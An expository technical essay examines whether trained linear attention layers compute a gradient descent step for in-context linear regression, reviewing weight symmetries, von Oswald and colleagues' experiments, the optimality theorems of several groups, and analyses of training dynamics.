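A layer with several heads adds up their outputs, so it can divide one computation among them in many ways. Suppose two heads share the same W_PV, and their key-query products have the input blocks [ 3, 1 ; 5, 2 ] and [ −2, −1 ; −5, −1 ]. The blocks add up to the identity, so the layer performs a plain gradient step although neither head does.

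In general, mixing the products of H linear heads through any invertible H × H matrix T leaves the layer's output unchanged. Each new W_PV is a combination of the old ones with coefficients from T, each new W_KQ is a combination of the old ones with coefficients from T⁻ᵀ, and these coefficients cancel in the sum over heads. For a single head, T is the number s. Comparing heads one at a time with the construction can therefore miss a match that exists only in their sum. The softmax rules out this general mixing but still allows two simpler changes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes reordering the heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes splitting one head into two that have the same key-query product and divide the original projection-value product between them in any proportion.

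With several layers, the weights can also change without changing the output because a later layer can undo what an earlier one did. Henry and colleagues analyse stacks of single-head linear attention in which each layer's output replaces the tokens. For almost all weights, and under mild conditions on the sizes, they find that only three kinds of change leave the stack's output the same: changes of scale, changes of the key-query basis, and invertible changes to the tokens one layer passes to the next, which the next layer reverses.

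The layers in the regression experiments have skip connections, meaning that they add their output to the tokens, and the theorem does not cover such layers. Skip connections do not break the scaling freedom within a layer, as Henry and colleagues expect them to, because s cancels before the layer adds its update to the token. They do prevent a free change of basis between layers, because the original token passes through alongside the update.

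Even so, a stack of layers with skip connections can have freedom in its weights that no single layer has. Suppose two layers each perform a plain gradient step, with the query left out of the sums. In the earlier example, where x_1 = (1, 0), y_1 = 2, x_2 = (1, 1) and y_2 = 1, step sizes of 1 and then 2 lead from zero to (1.5, 0.5) and then to (1, −0.5). Step sizes of 2 and then 1 lead to (3, 1) and then to the same endpoint, (1, −0.5). Swapping plain gradient steps on a squared error never changes the endpoint, so two networks can make identical predictions even though no rescaling within a layer makes their weights match. Von Oswald and colleagues report further ambiguity in deeper networks with different weights in each layer, where scalings in one layer affect the others.

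For deep attention with the softmax, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) listed the question as open in January 2026. Konda answered it in October for single-head stacks without skip connections. For almost all weights, the function determines the combined value map and every layer's key-query product, when expressed in the coordinates of the original input. Detecting a difference can still be hard in practice. In stacks of two, three and four layers, the last key-query product affects no derivative of the output at zero input below the 7th, 19th and 55th order respectively.

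## Reading the weights of a trained layer

A trained layer has the weights of a gradient step only if 120 numbers have the right values after rescaling. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers and compared them with the construction, first by their predictions and then by their weights.

### The experiment and its baseline

Their main experiment uses the noiseless task with ten context pairs, ten dimensions and inputs between −1 and 1. The four weight matrices start with very small random entries, with a stated standard deviation of 0.002. Adam updates them with a learning rate of 0.001 and no regularisation, using 2,048 new tasks for each update. The plotted runs last about 5,000 updates, or roughly ten million tasks, and cover five random seeds.

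The baseline is the hand-built layer with w_0 = 0, whose only free number is the step size η. Von Oswald and colleagues chose η by line search, trying many values on 10,000 tasks and keeping the best. A replication on ICLR Blogposts (2024), the blog track of a machine-learning conference, derives a formula for it instead. Write s for the sum Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query) in one task. Then the best step size is

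η = n · (Σ y_query s) / (Σ s²),

where the outer sums run over tasks. The formula agrees with the line search to numerical precision and takes 10 milliseconds to compute instead of 10 seconds.

Since the distribution of the tasks is known, exact averages can replace the sums. For these inputs, (1/n)XXᵀ averages I/3 and its square averages 0.22·I, so the best η is (1/3)/0.22, or about 1.52. A single step with this η leaves 1 − (1/3)²/0.22, or 49.5%, of the loss from always answering zero.

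The plotted losses are about eight times smaller than the stated set-up implies. The plots show about 0.2 for gradient descent and 0.4 for the untrained layer, but inputs between −1 and 1 would give 1.65 and 3.33. Plotting half the squared error and drawing inputs from −½ to ½ would together explain the difference. Some eigenvalues in the paper's appendix also suggest the narrower range. With 100 context pairs and inputs between −1 and 1, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ would average 33, but the largest that von Oswald and colleagues report across 10,000 tasks is 17.2. The narrower range gives an average of 8.3, which is consistent with that maximum. Neither change affects the ratio between two losses, so it is safer to compare losses with that of gradient descent than to quote 0.2.

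### Predictions and fitted vectors

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained and hand-built layers on 10,000 new tasks. They measured the difference between the two layers' predictions and took the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query. Because the prediction is a single number that depends linearly on x_query, its derivative is the ten-component vector ŵ that the layer has in effect fitted to the context pairs. They compared the two layers' vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the distance between them.

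By the end of training, the layer's loss equals that of gradient descent, the cosine similarity is almost 1, and both differences are close to zero. The losses also agree for other sizes with n = d. Von Oswald and colleagues do not expect exact agreement, because the layer's starting vector w_0 is hidden in its weights and may not be exactly zero.

Equal losses alone would be weak evidence about the weights, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Moving η 10% away from its best value raises the loss by only 1%. If the off-diagonal entries in the input block of W_KQ, which should all be zero, were each 5% as large as the diagonal entries, with random signs, the loss would rise by about 2%, which is hard to see on a plot. The fitted vectors are a much more sensitive test. In that case they would differ by about 15% of their length, and their cosine similarity would drop to about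 0.99.

Von Oswald and colleagues then examined the weights, because different algorithms can make matching predictions. This is less of a concern for a single linear layer, since only the construction and its rescalings compute the gradient descent step exactly. Close agreement on thousands of varied tasks therefore already implies that the weight entries that affect the predictions are close to the construction.

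That inference depends on knowing the architecture. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks, which read the pairs one after another, learn the same one-step rule on this task. ICLR Blogposts tested LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Those that read the prompt in one direction never matched a gradient step, but those that read it in both directions came close once they had at least two layers, although their cosine similarity stayed a little below 1. None of these networks has the two attention products, so a near-match in predictions is evidence about attention weights only if the network is known to be an attention layer.

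### The matrices side by side

The most direct evidence is a pair of heat maps in von Oswald and colleagues' appendix, which show W_KQ and W_PV for one trained layer. W_KQ has a uniform diagonal in its input block, and W_PV has one large entry, in the bottom right corner. After correcting by a single number, they call this "a perfect resemblance of our construction". In the main text, they write more cautiously that the weights "(approximately) coincide".

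The correction fixes the shared scale by dividing the trained W_KQ by β, the mean of its diagonal, and multiplying W_PV by β. For example, if W_KQ had −0.5 along its diagonal and W_PV had 3.04 in its corner, β would be −0.5 and the corrected values would be 1 and −1.52, as in the construction.

A one-number correction cannot make the other 120 numbers match, because it would leave an uneven diagonal uneven and large off-diagonal entries large. The corner of W_PV gives a further check, since β comes only from W_KQ and η from a separate line search. This check is not fully independent, because training and the line search minimise the same loss. If the rest of the layer has the right form, the corner must also be right.

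Von Oswald and colleagues then averaged the corrected products with the hand-built ones, entry by entry. The resulting layer had the same loss as the two originals. The products must be corrected before averaging. If a perfect trained layer had both signs reversed, the uncorrected average would be zero everywhere and the layer would predict nothing. If its W_PV were three times too large and its W_KQ three times too small, the averaged layer would take a step 4/3 times the right size.

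Averaging the trained weights with those of the construction helps rule out a distant solution that happens to have the same loss, because the midpoint between two unrelated solutions usually has a high loss. It is a poor test for small differences, because it halves each deviation from the construction. The extra loss grows with the square of the deviation, so the averaged layer has only about a quarter of the trained layer's extra loss. If the trained layer's loss is already indistinguishable from that of gradient descent, the averaged layer's loss will be too.

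Von Oswald and colleagues do not report a numerical distance between the trained and constructed matrices. The direct comparison of weights therefore relies on looking at one layer's heat maps, and the best quantitative support is the agreement of the fitted vectors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and outputs

A layer might match gradient descent on its training tasks but not on others. To check this, von Oswald and colleagues drew all inputs from the range −α to α, with α between 0.5 and 2, without retraining or retuning anything. The trained layer, gradient descent and the averaged layer had the same loss at every α. At α = 2, the effective step is four times too large and all three do badly. By the averages above, their loss is about five times that of always predicting zero.

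Failing in the same way looks like strong evidence of a shared algorithm, but here it follows almost entirely from the equal training losses. Every term in a single layer's prediction is a product of three inputs, whatever the weights, because each output y_i is itself linear in x_i. Scaling the inputs by α therefore multiplies the prediction of any such layer by α³. Let t be the true output and p the prediction at the training scale, and write ⟨·⟩ for an average over tasks. The loss at scale α is

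⟨(αt − α³p)²⟩ = α²⟨t²⟩ − 2α⁴⟨tp⟩ + α⁶⟨p²⟩.

Training scales p until further rescaling would not lower the loss, so ⟨tp⟩ = ⟨p²⟩. The line search for η does the same for the hand-built layer. The loss at α = 1 is then ⟨t²⟩ − ⟨p²⟩, so two layers with the same training loss have the same ⟨p²⟩, and therefore the same loss at every α, even if their weights are quite different.

Scaling the hidden vector w by α is more informative. This multiplies all the outputs by α, and a gradient step from zero then multiplies its prediction by α as well. Stray entries in the last row of W_PV or the bottom row of W_KQ would add terms to the layer's prediction that contain either no context output or a squared one. Those terms would scale differently, so the layer's loss would diverge from that of gradient descent as α moved away from 1, but the trained layer's loss showed no such divergence.

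Another test drew each task's inputs at random from a normal, an exponential or a Laplace distribution, none of which was used in training. The trained layer again behaved very much like gradient descent. This test can reveal errors that the training inputs would not. Exponential inputs are all positive, so the effects of small off-diagonal entries in W_KQ can add up, whereas they tend to cancel when inputs are spread evenly around zero.

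### Applying the layer fifty times

If the layer performs a gradient step, applying it again to its own output should perform another. Von Oswald and colleagues tried this with a layer trained for a single pass. Both the trained layer and gradient descent quickly diverged, because their step size was optimal for a single step but too large for repeated steps. When they multiplied each update by a damping factor of 0.75, the two losses fell together over 50 passes. At other damping strengths, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained layer.

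ICLR Blogposts could not reproduce the result with a factor of 0.75 and needed 0.70. The eigenvalues of (1/n)XXᵀ may explain why. A step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ημ, where μ is the eigenvalue, so the error grows whenever ημ exceeds 2. Von Oswald and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 4.6 for XXᵀ across 10,000 tasks with ten pairs each. If their inputs did run from −½ to ½, this corresponds to μ = 1.84 for inputs between −1 and 1, and ημ is about 2.8. Every task would then converge only if the damping factor were below about 0.72. With 0.75, the error would grow slowly on a few rare tasks, and whether this is noticeable would depend on the sample of tasks and the number of passes.

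Repeating the layer also makes the prediction depend on the upper rows of W_PV, which have no effect in a single pass. If they held large values, the first pass would corrupt the inputs x_i and the second would fit the wrong data. The repeated layer works because those rows are close to zero, although the training loss did not push them there.

### Entries that were near zero from the start

All 242 entries of the two products are close to zero before training, because the matrices behind them start with such small entries. The construction has zeros in 231 of these places, so an untrained layer already looks like the construction almost everywhere, which matters when reading the heat maps.

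| Entries | Number | In the construction | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of the input block of W_KQ, and the corner of W_PV | 11 | nonzero | together they perform the step |
| Rest of the input block of W_KQ, first ten entries of its bottom row, and first ten entries of the last row of W_PV | 110 | 0 | would spoil the step if nonzero |
| Last column of W_KQ, and first ten rows of W_PV | 121 | 0 | none |

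The 121 entries in the last row of the table get no training signal. The gradient is exactly zero for the first ten rows of P and the last column of W_Q, so without regularization Adam leaves them at their initial values. The corresponding entries of W_PV and W_KQ can still change as W_V and W_K change, but they stay small because one of their two factors stays small. Dark areas in these parts of the heat maps therefore reflect the initialization.

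Theoretical papers on these layers often make the distinction explicit. For example, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses asterisks to mark some entries of its attention matrices as "values that do not matter". It initializes other entries to zero because the layer can reach the lowest loss without them.

The 110 entries in the middle row are a less clear case. Once the rest of the layer is close to the construction, a nonzero value in any of them raises the loss, so training keeps them small. But training never had to remove large values from them. When all 110 are zero, their average gradient is also zero, because the tasks are symmetric. For instance, the vectors w and −w are equally likely, and switching between them reverses the sign of every output, so any product with an odd number of outputs averages to zero. Mahankali and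 colleagues use this argument in their proof to discard terms of the gradient. Reversing the sign of one input coordinate gives a similar argument for the off-diagonal entries.

Training clearly produced only one part of the match, the growth of the other eleven entries. The ten diagonal entries of W_KQ grew to nearly the same value, the corner of W_PV grew to fit the best step size, and the 110 neighbouring entries did not grow with them. This is real evidence, but much less than 242 agreements. Starting from larger random weights would be a harder test, because training would have to shrink the 110 entries. The 121 idle entries would probably stay visibly different from the construction, so a fair comparison would have to leave them out.

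### Replications on one layer

A replication in ICLR Blogposts repeated the training with several numbers of context pairs. Each time, the layer's loss, predictions and fitted vectors converged to those of the hand-built layer, and they converged faster with more pairs. This is good support for the claim that the trained layer behaves like the hand-built one. The replication compares no weight matrices, so its only evidence about the weights comes from the fitted vectors. The dependence on the random seed that von Oswald and colleagues noticed also remains, with some runs making almost no progress for a long time before the loss drops.

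*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) checks trained weights numerically on a related task. It trains a linear attention layer to clean up a noisy vector, using a prompt of examples from the same subspace. Here too, theory predicts that both products should be multiples of the identity, and that their scale factors should multiply to 1/(σ_0² + σ_Z²), where σ_0² is the variance of the signal and σ_Z² that of the noise. With σ_0² = 2 and σ_Z² = 1, the prediction is 1/3. The trained matrices were nearly diagonal, and the product of their mean diagonal entries was 0.327. Different seeds gave similar weights, apart from reversed signs.

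The small shortfall from 1/3 probably comes from the finite prompt rather than a failure of training, since 1/3 is exact only for an infinitely long prompt. This experiment used 500 examples from eight-dimensional subspaces. For normally distributed examples, the best multiple is then 1/3 divided by 1 + 9/500, or about 0.327. A single linear attention layer therefore reached weights that can be calculated in advance, and the agreement can be measured. The result does not confirm the gradient descent construction, because the task has no outputs y_i and no regression step.

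## Which weights minimise the training loss

The experiments show that trained layers end up close to the construction, but not why. One possible explanation is that no other weights let a single layer predict better. Three groups proved this for normally distributed data in mid-2023. Ahn and colleagues published first, followed shortly by Zhang and colleagues, who also studied the course of training, and Mahankali and colleagues. All three groups looked for a global minimum, meaning weights with the lowest possible loss, averaged over all tasks.

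Ahn et al. and Mahankali et al. assume different things about the data in their theorems. N(0, Σ) is the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.

| Theorem | Inputs | Task | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | N(0, Σ) | linear, w from N(0, I), no noise | one preconditioned step |
| Mahankali and colleagues, first | N(0, I) | linear, w from N(0, I), noisy outputs | one plain step |
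| Mahankali and colleagues, second | N(0, Σ) | linear, w from N(0, Σ⁻¹), noisy outputs | one step with a multiple of Σ⁻¹ |
| Mahankali and colleagues, third | N(0, I) | random nonlinear function, noisy outputs | one plain step |

Ahn and colleagues show that certain weights are a global minimum of the training loss. Mahankali and colleagues prove the stronger result that every global minimum computes the gradient descent step.

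### The proof for standard normal data

Suppose the outputs are y_i = w·x_i + ε_i, where the noise ε_i has variance σ². A gradient step from zero gives the weight vector ηg, where g = (1/n)Xy. (Mahankali and colleagues put the context inputs in the rows of X and omit the 1/n, so they write Xᵀy.) For each prompt, the layer in effect fits some vector v and predicts v·x_query.

The proof begins by turning the loss into a distance. The best possible prediction uses the average of all hidden vectors that could have produced the context pairs, weighted by their probability. For normal data this average is the ridge estimate

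r = ((1/n)XXᵀ + (σ²/n)I)⁻¹ g,

which becomes least squares when there is no noise. If the layer uses v instead, its expected squared error is the error that r would make plus the squared distance between v and r. With ⟨·⟩ for an average over tasks,

loss = C + ⟨‖v − r‖²⟩,

where C doesn't depend on the weights. Training therefore pulls the layer towards ridge regression. It can't get all the way, because r contains an inverse matrix and v is a polynomial.

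To find which parts of v can reduce the loss, let (u, c) again be the last row of W_PV with the sign flip included, and let M and bᵀ be the blocks of W_KQ that affect the prediction. Expanding the layer's formula gives terms with no context output, terms with one, and terms with the square of one. The terms with one output combine into Bg, where B = cMᵀ + buᵀ.

The terms with no output or a squared output can't reduce the loss. Their products with r or g contain an odd number of outputs, and these products average to zero because the distributions of w and the noise are both symmetric about zero.

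What remains is to replace r, which the layer can't compute, by a multiple of g, which it can. Expanding the squares gives, for any number η,

⟨‖v − r‖²⟩ = ⟨‖v − ηg‖²⟩ − 2⟨v·(r − ηg)⟩ + constant.

Only the part Bg of v contributes to the middle term, so that term depends on the data only through the matrices ⟨r gᵀ⟩ and ⟨g gᵀ⟩. Because of the rotation symmetry of the tasks, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and one value of η makes ⟨(r − ηg)gᵀ⟩ zero:

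η = ⟨r·g⟩ / ⟨‖g‖²⟩.

With this η the middle term vanishes for all weights, leaving

loss = C₁ + ⟨‖v − ηg‖²⟩.

Mahankali and colleagues derive the same formula by showing that two loss functions have equal gradients everywhere. Expanding the squares gives a shorter proof that uses the same two symmetries.

The hand-built layer has v = ηg, so its loss is the minimum, C₁. Any other layer with that loss must also have v = ηg, so its entries must match the hand-built ones up to the shared scale.

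### The best step size

Working out the two averages simplifies the formula for η. Since r is the average of w given the context pairs, ⟨r·g⟩ equals ⟨w·g⟩. For a fixed w, the vector y_i x_i averages to w, so ⟨w·g⟩ = ⟨‖w‖²⟩ = d.

The other average is

⟨‖g‖²⟩ = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ⟨y_i y_j (x_i·x_j)⟩.

There are n(n − 1) terms with i ≠ j, and each averages d. The n terms with i = j are larger. Each is the average of y_i²‖x_i‖², which is d(d + 2) from the signal and σ²d from the noise. The total is d(n + d + 1 + σ²)/n, and therefore

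η = n / (n + d + 1 + σ²).

This is the step size for the loss averaged over the n pairs. Mahankali and colleagues use the summed loss, so their step size is n times smaller. The formula also follows from a more general one for inputs with any covariance, which Wu, Zou and colleagues derive in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023).

The best step η is always smaller than 1. The vector g equals w on average, but it varies around w from prompt to prompt, even without noise, because each entry of g also includes contributions from the other entries of w. Shrinking g reduces the error from this variation. More context pairs reduce the variation, so η approaches 1 as n grows.

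The lowest loss, measured against the noiseless target w·x_query, is

d − ηd = d(d + 1 + σ²) / (n + d + 1 + σ²).

For n = d = 10 without noise, the step size is 10/21 (about 0.476) and the loss is 110/21 (about 5.24). Always predicting zero gives a loss of 10.

The formula loss = C₁ + ⟨‖v − ηg‖²⟩ also converts a loss into a distance from the gradient step. In this example, if a trained layer's loss is 1% above the minimum, its vector v typically differs from ηg by about 10% of the length of ηg.

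### How far one step falls short

Least squares has no error in this example, while the best linear attention layer has slightly more than half the error of always predicting zero. Other prompt lengths give the following losses for d = 10 without noise.

| Context pairs n | Best step size | Loss of the best layer | Loss of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 6.88 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 5.24 | 0 |
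| 20 | 0.65 | 3.55 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 |

With five pairs, no method can do better than least squares. Beyond ten pairs, more pairs do not improve least squares, while the attention layer needs about a hundred pairs to remove 90% of the error. "Optimal" in the title of Mahankali and colleagues' paper therefore means optimal among single linear attention layers.

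Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the pretrained layer achieves nearly the same risk as optimally tuned ridge regression. That seems to conflict with this table, and it can't hold in every setting, since their formula gives the 5.24 above where least squares gives 0.

As the noise grows, the loss of the best layer approaches that of ridge regression. For n = d = 10 and a noise variance of 1, the best layer has a loss of 5.45 and ridge regression about 2.9. At a noise variance of 10 the losses are 6.77 and about 6.3, and at 100 both are 9.17. The losses converge because the ridge penalty σ²/n grows with the noise, and a heavily penalised ridge estimate is close to a small gradient step. Wu and colleagues also count the noise in the query's own output, which adds σ² to both losses and makes the relative gap smaller.

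### Inputs that vary more in some directions

If the inputs have covariance Σ, a plain step is no longer the best choice. Ahn and colleagues take w from N(0, I) and find a global minimum in which the input block of W_KQ is a preconditioner A, up to the usual sign and scale. It has the same eigenvectors as Σ. In the direction where Σ has eigenvalue λ_i, the entry of A is

1 / [ ((n+1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k ].

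As n grows, this approaches 1/λ_i, so A approaches Σ⁻¹ and the layer corrects for the average spread of the inputs. The second term in the bracket, which is the same in every direction, keeps the entries of A from becoming large where λ_i is small. Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regulariser that matters most when the prompt is short.

The loss is not convex in the weights, because the entries of W_PV multiply those of W_KQ, so their proof splits it into d pieces, one for each entry of the query. Each piece depends only on a matrix of products of weights and is convex in that matrix, so a point where its gradient is zero is a minimum. They find such a point for each piece and show that one layer can reach all d minima at once.

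In Mahankali and colleagues' second theorem, w is drawn from N(0, Σ⁻¹) instead. The preconditioner is then exactly proportional to Σ⁻¹ for every n. The proof uses a change of variables. The rescaled inputs Σ^(−1/2)x and the rescaled hidden vector Σ^(1/2)w are both standard normal and give the same outputs, so the first theorem applies, with the same step size.

The two answers differ noticeably for short prompts. Take d = 2, n = 10, no noise, and Σ = diag(4, 1), so the first input coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 1.

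| Task prior | Diagonal of A | Share of each entry of w recovered on average |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, I) | 0.204, 0.625 | 81.6%, 62.5% |
| N(0, Σ⁻¹) | 0.192, 0.769 | 76.9%, 76.9% |

The last column is A_i λ_i, because entry i of g averages λ_i w_i.

The whole difference comes from the task prior. Let ψ_i be the variance of w_i, and let V = Σ_k ψ_k λ_k, the average squared output. Repeating the calculation of the best step size separately for each coordinate gives

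A_i = 1 / [ ((n+1)/n) λ_i + V/(nψ_i) ].

Setting every ψ_i to 1 gives the formula from Ahn and colleagues, and setting every ψ_i to 1/λ_i gives the one from Mahankali and colleagues. Output noise adds σ² to V.

Under N(0, I), the first coordinate contributes four fifths of the output's variance. This contribution acts as noise when the layer estimates w_2, so the best layer shrinks its estimate of w_2 more than its estimate of w_1. Under N(0, Σ⁻¹), the hidden vector is smaller where the inputs are larger, so both coordinates contribute equally to the output and the best layer shrinks both estimates by the same factor.

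On tasks with w from N(0, I), the lowest loss is 1.11. The loss is only 4% higher with the preconditioner for the other prior, but 25% higher with the best plain step (η = 0.2125). Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially by learning a preconditioner, but only slightly more by getting it exactly right. Determining which of the two theorems a trained layer matches would require looking at its weights, where the ratio of the two diagonal entries should be about 3.1 for one prior and 4 for the other.

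Ahn and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether another global minimum makes different predictions. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) rule this out in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*. They prove that the best linear attention layer has the same loss as the best preconditioned step whenever all averages of an odd number of data entries are zero. They also give conditions under which the best predictor is unique, which independent normal inputs and hidden vectors satisfy. Since A has rank d, the comparison of coefficients for d ≥ 2 then fixes the relevant weights up to one scale.

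### Uniform inputs

None of the 2023 theorems covers the main experiment of von Oswald and colleagues. That experiment draws its inputs uniformly from a cube, and most rotations change this distribution, so the argument from rotations does not apply.

Smaller symmetries are enough. Li and colleagues' result applies because uniform inputs between −1 and 1 are as likely to be positive as negative, and it reduces the problem to finding the best matrix B in v = Bg. Since the covariance of the query is a multiple of the identity, the best B is ⟨w gᵀ⟩⟨g gᵀ⟩⁻¹. Two changes to the tasks then determine its form:

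- Reverse the sign of one coordinate in every input and in w. The outputs stay the same and the new task is equally likely, but that coordinate of g changes sign. Every off-diagonal entry of ⟨g gᵀ⟩ must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero.
- Swap two coordinates in every input and in w. Again the outputs stay the same and the new task is equally likely, so the corresponding diagonal entries are equal.

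The same reasoning applies to ⟨w gᵀ⟩. Both matrices are multiples of the identity, so B is too, and the best layer takes a plain gradient step. This holds for any inputs whose coordinates are independent, identically distributed and symmetric around zero.

The shape of the distribution still affects the step size. Let s² be the variance of an input entry and κ its average fourth power divided by s⁴. Without noise, the best step is

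η = (1/s²) · n / (n + d + κ − 2).

For a normal distribution κ is 3, which gives the earlier formula when s² = 1. For a uniform distribution κ is 1.8. With n = d = 10 and inputs uniform between −1 and 1, η = 3 · 10/19.8, or about 1.52, the same value that the exact averages gave for the baseline in the experiment. The remaining share of the loss is 49.5% for uniform inputs and 52.4% for normal inputs. It is slightly lower for uniform inputs because their lengths vary less.

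Li and colleagues' condition also allows the context inputs to depend on the query, as when a retrieval system picks examples similar to the question. The best layer still takes one preconditioned step, but it needs fewer examples. Li and colleagues find that if the inputs have correlation α with the query, the effective number of context pairs grows by a factor of α²d + 1, which is 3.5 for α = 0.5 and d = 10.

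### Nonlinear targets and nonlinear attention

In their third theorem, Mahankali and colleagues replace w·x with a random nonlinear function f(x). The inputs are standard normal, and rotating them or reversing the sign of f must not change the distribution of f. A two-layer neural network with independent standard normal weights qualifies, because rotating its inputs is equivalent to rotating its first-layer weights, which does not change their distribution. The best single layer still takes one plain gradient step on linear regression, possibly with a different η.

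The proof is nearly the same. It replaces the ridge estimate with the best linear predictor of the query's output given the context, then uses the same two symmetries. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the layer cannot use more complicated structure in the outputs.

The theorem shows that the result is robust, but also that it depends heavily on the architecture. For example, suppose the targets are f(x) = xᵀSx, where S is a random symmetric matrix whose distribution doesn't change under rotations or a reversal of sign. The inputs x and −x then have the same output, so no linear function of the query can help predict its target. The theorem still applies, but the best step size is zero, so the best layer always predicts zero and is a gradient step on linear regression only in a trivial sense.

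Ahn and colleagues also study a layer with a nonlinearity in the attention. They pass each dot product through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and assume that the last row of W_KQ is zero. For standard normal data without noise, a global minimum again has a multiple of the identity in the input block. The multiple is now

1 / [ (1/2)(n−1)/n + (d+2)/n ],

or about 0.61 for n = d = 10.

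The matrices look just like the construction, but the layer no longer performs a gradient step on linear regression. It leaves out every context pair whose input has a negative dot product with the query, so its prediction isn't linear in the query. Its loss at these weights is 6.97, compared with 5.24 for linear attention. Identifying the algorithm from the pattern in the weights therefore requires knowing what the rest of the layer does.

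### The best weights and the trained ones

All these theorems describe the global minimum of the loss. A layer that reached it would have the weights of a gradient step, plain or preconditioned depending on the data, but the theorems don't establish that training reaches it.

Because the loss isn't convex, it has critical points, where the gradient is zero, that are not minima. The simplest has W_KQ and W_PV both zero. Changing either product alone leaves the prediction at zero, so the gradient is zero, but for n = d = 10 the loss is 10, well above the minimum of 5.24. The layers that von Oswald and colleagues train start close to this point because their initial weights are very small.

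Wu and colleagues train the d × d preconditioner directly instead of the attention matrices. The loss is convex in the preconditioner and has a single minimum, so the best preconditioner is much easier to find. They note that the loss is non-convex in the original attention weights, and leave training those to future work.

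## Whether training arrives at those weights

Training can lead a layer to the critical point at zero even from nonzero starting weights. As before, (u, c) is the last row of W_PV, and M and bᵀ are the input block and bottom row of W_KQ. Suppose the inputs are standard normal with n = d = 10, and training starts with u = b = 0, c = 0.1 and M = −(0.1/√10)·I. Because c and M have opposite signs, the layer steps in the wrong direction, and its loss starts slightly above 10. Training shrinks c and M together towards zero, where it stalls.

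That start would rarely occur by chance, and even the slightest change in c would eventually let the layer escape. Still, it shows that explaining the match requires identifying which starting weights lead to the construction and how long the layer stays at other weights before reaching it.

### A family of starts that converges

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their inputs come from N(0, Σ), their hidden vectors are standard normal, and the outputs have no noise. They train the two products directly instead of the four matrices behind them, starting from

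W_PV = c_0 · [ 0, 0 ; 0, 1 ] and W_KQ = c_0 · [ ΘΘᵀ, 0 ; 0, 0 ].

Here c_0 is a positive number, and Θ is any d × d matrix for which ΣΘ is not zero and the squared entries of ΘΘᵀ sum to 1. The matrix ΘΘᵀ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which rules out the opposite signs of the example above. (The corner of W_PV is positive because their model reads off the prediction without a final sign flip.)

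The start also has to be small enough. If a_min is the smallest eigenvalue of A, the best preconditioner, the condition is

c_0² < 2a_min/√d.

For standard normal inputs with n = d = 10, this allows any c_0 below about 0.55. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimum with

W_KQ = (1/√‖A‖) · [ A, 0 ; 0, 0 ] and W_PV = √‖A‖ · [ 0, 0 ; 0, 1 ],

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. In the example, A is 0.476·I. The diagonal of W_KQ tends to 0.388 and the corner of W_PV to 1.23, and their product is the best step size, 0.476.

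The proof depends on keeping c away from zero. A layer with c = 0 and u = 0 always predicts zero, and the condition on c_0 guarantees that the starting weights have a lower loss than that layer. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so c can't reach zero. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a positive lower bound on c, and then a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, meaning that along the training path the squared length of the gradient is at least a positive constant μ times the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum). The gradient can therefore vanish on this path only at the minimum, and the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

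This guarantee greatly overestimates training time. For n = d = 10, c_0 = 0.01 and M initially proportional to the identity, μ is about 0.000004, so the guaranteed time scale is about 240,000 units. In an exact solution for the same case, given below, training takes about two units.

### A conserved quantity fixes the scale

When u and b are zero, the loss depends on c and M only through their product, so multiplying one and dividing the other by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The initial weights determine the scale of each at the limit of training.

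To see why, use the eigenvectors of Σ as coordinates. Let λ_i be the variance of the inputs in direction i, a_i the corresponding entry of A, and m_i the diagonal entries of M. If M is diagonal in these coordinates, gradient flow gives

dm_i/dt = cλ_i²(1 − cm_i/a_i)

dc/dt = Σ_i m_i λ_i²(1 − cm_i/a_i).

Multiplying the first equation by m_i and summing over i gives the same result as multiplying the second by c. Therefore c² and ‖M‖² change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant. This also holds when M has off-diagonal entries. In the initializations that Zhang and colleagues consider, both quantities equal c_0², so the difference is zero throughout training. At the end of training, c = ‖M‖ and cM = A, so c = √‖A‖.

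In the hand-built layer, with ones on the diagonal of W_KQ and 0.476 in the corner, c² − ‖M‖² has a different value, about −9.8. Gradient flow from a small start therefore can't reach those exact weights, but it does reach weights that make identical predictions.

Training all four matrices changes the balance again. Each matrix appears once in the prediction, so gradient flow conserves the differences between their squared norms, and starting from very small weights leaves the four norms nearly equal. For n = d = 10, the diagonal entries of W_KQ would be 0.218 and the corner entry of W_PV would be 2.18, with the product still 0.476. Von Oswald and colleagues use Adam, which doesn't conserve these differences, so the calculation doesn't predict the scale of their layers. It does show that the scale they divide out before comparing weights depends on how they trained the layer, not on which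 algorithm it runs.

### What the starting weights give away

The assumed initialization sets u and b to zero, as the construction requires. Zhang and colleagues prove that both stay at zero because the gradients for u and b average to zero over the tasks. In ten dimensions, u and b make up 20 of the 121 entries that affect the prediction, so those 20 are settled before training begins.

For the remaining entries, the theorem is more demanding than the experiments. M can start with all hundred entries equal, so that its off-diagonal entries are as large as its diagonal ones. Training then has to remove the off-diagonal entries, whereas in von Oswald and colleagues' runs they begin near zero. The equation for an off-diagonal entry has no term that makes it grow:

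dm_ij/dt = −c²λ_iλ_j m_ij/a_i.

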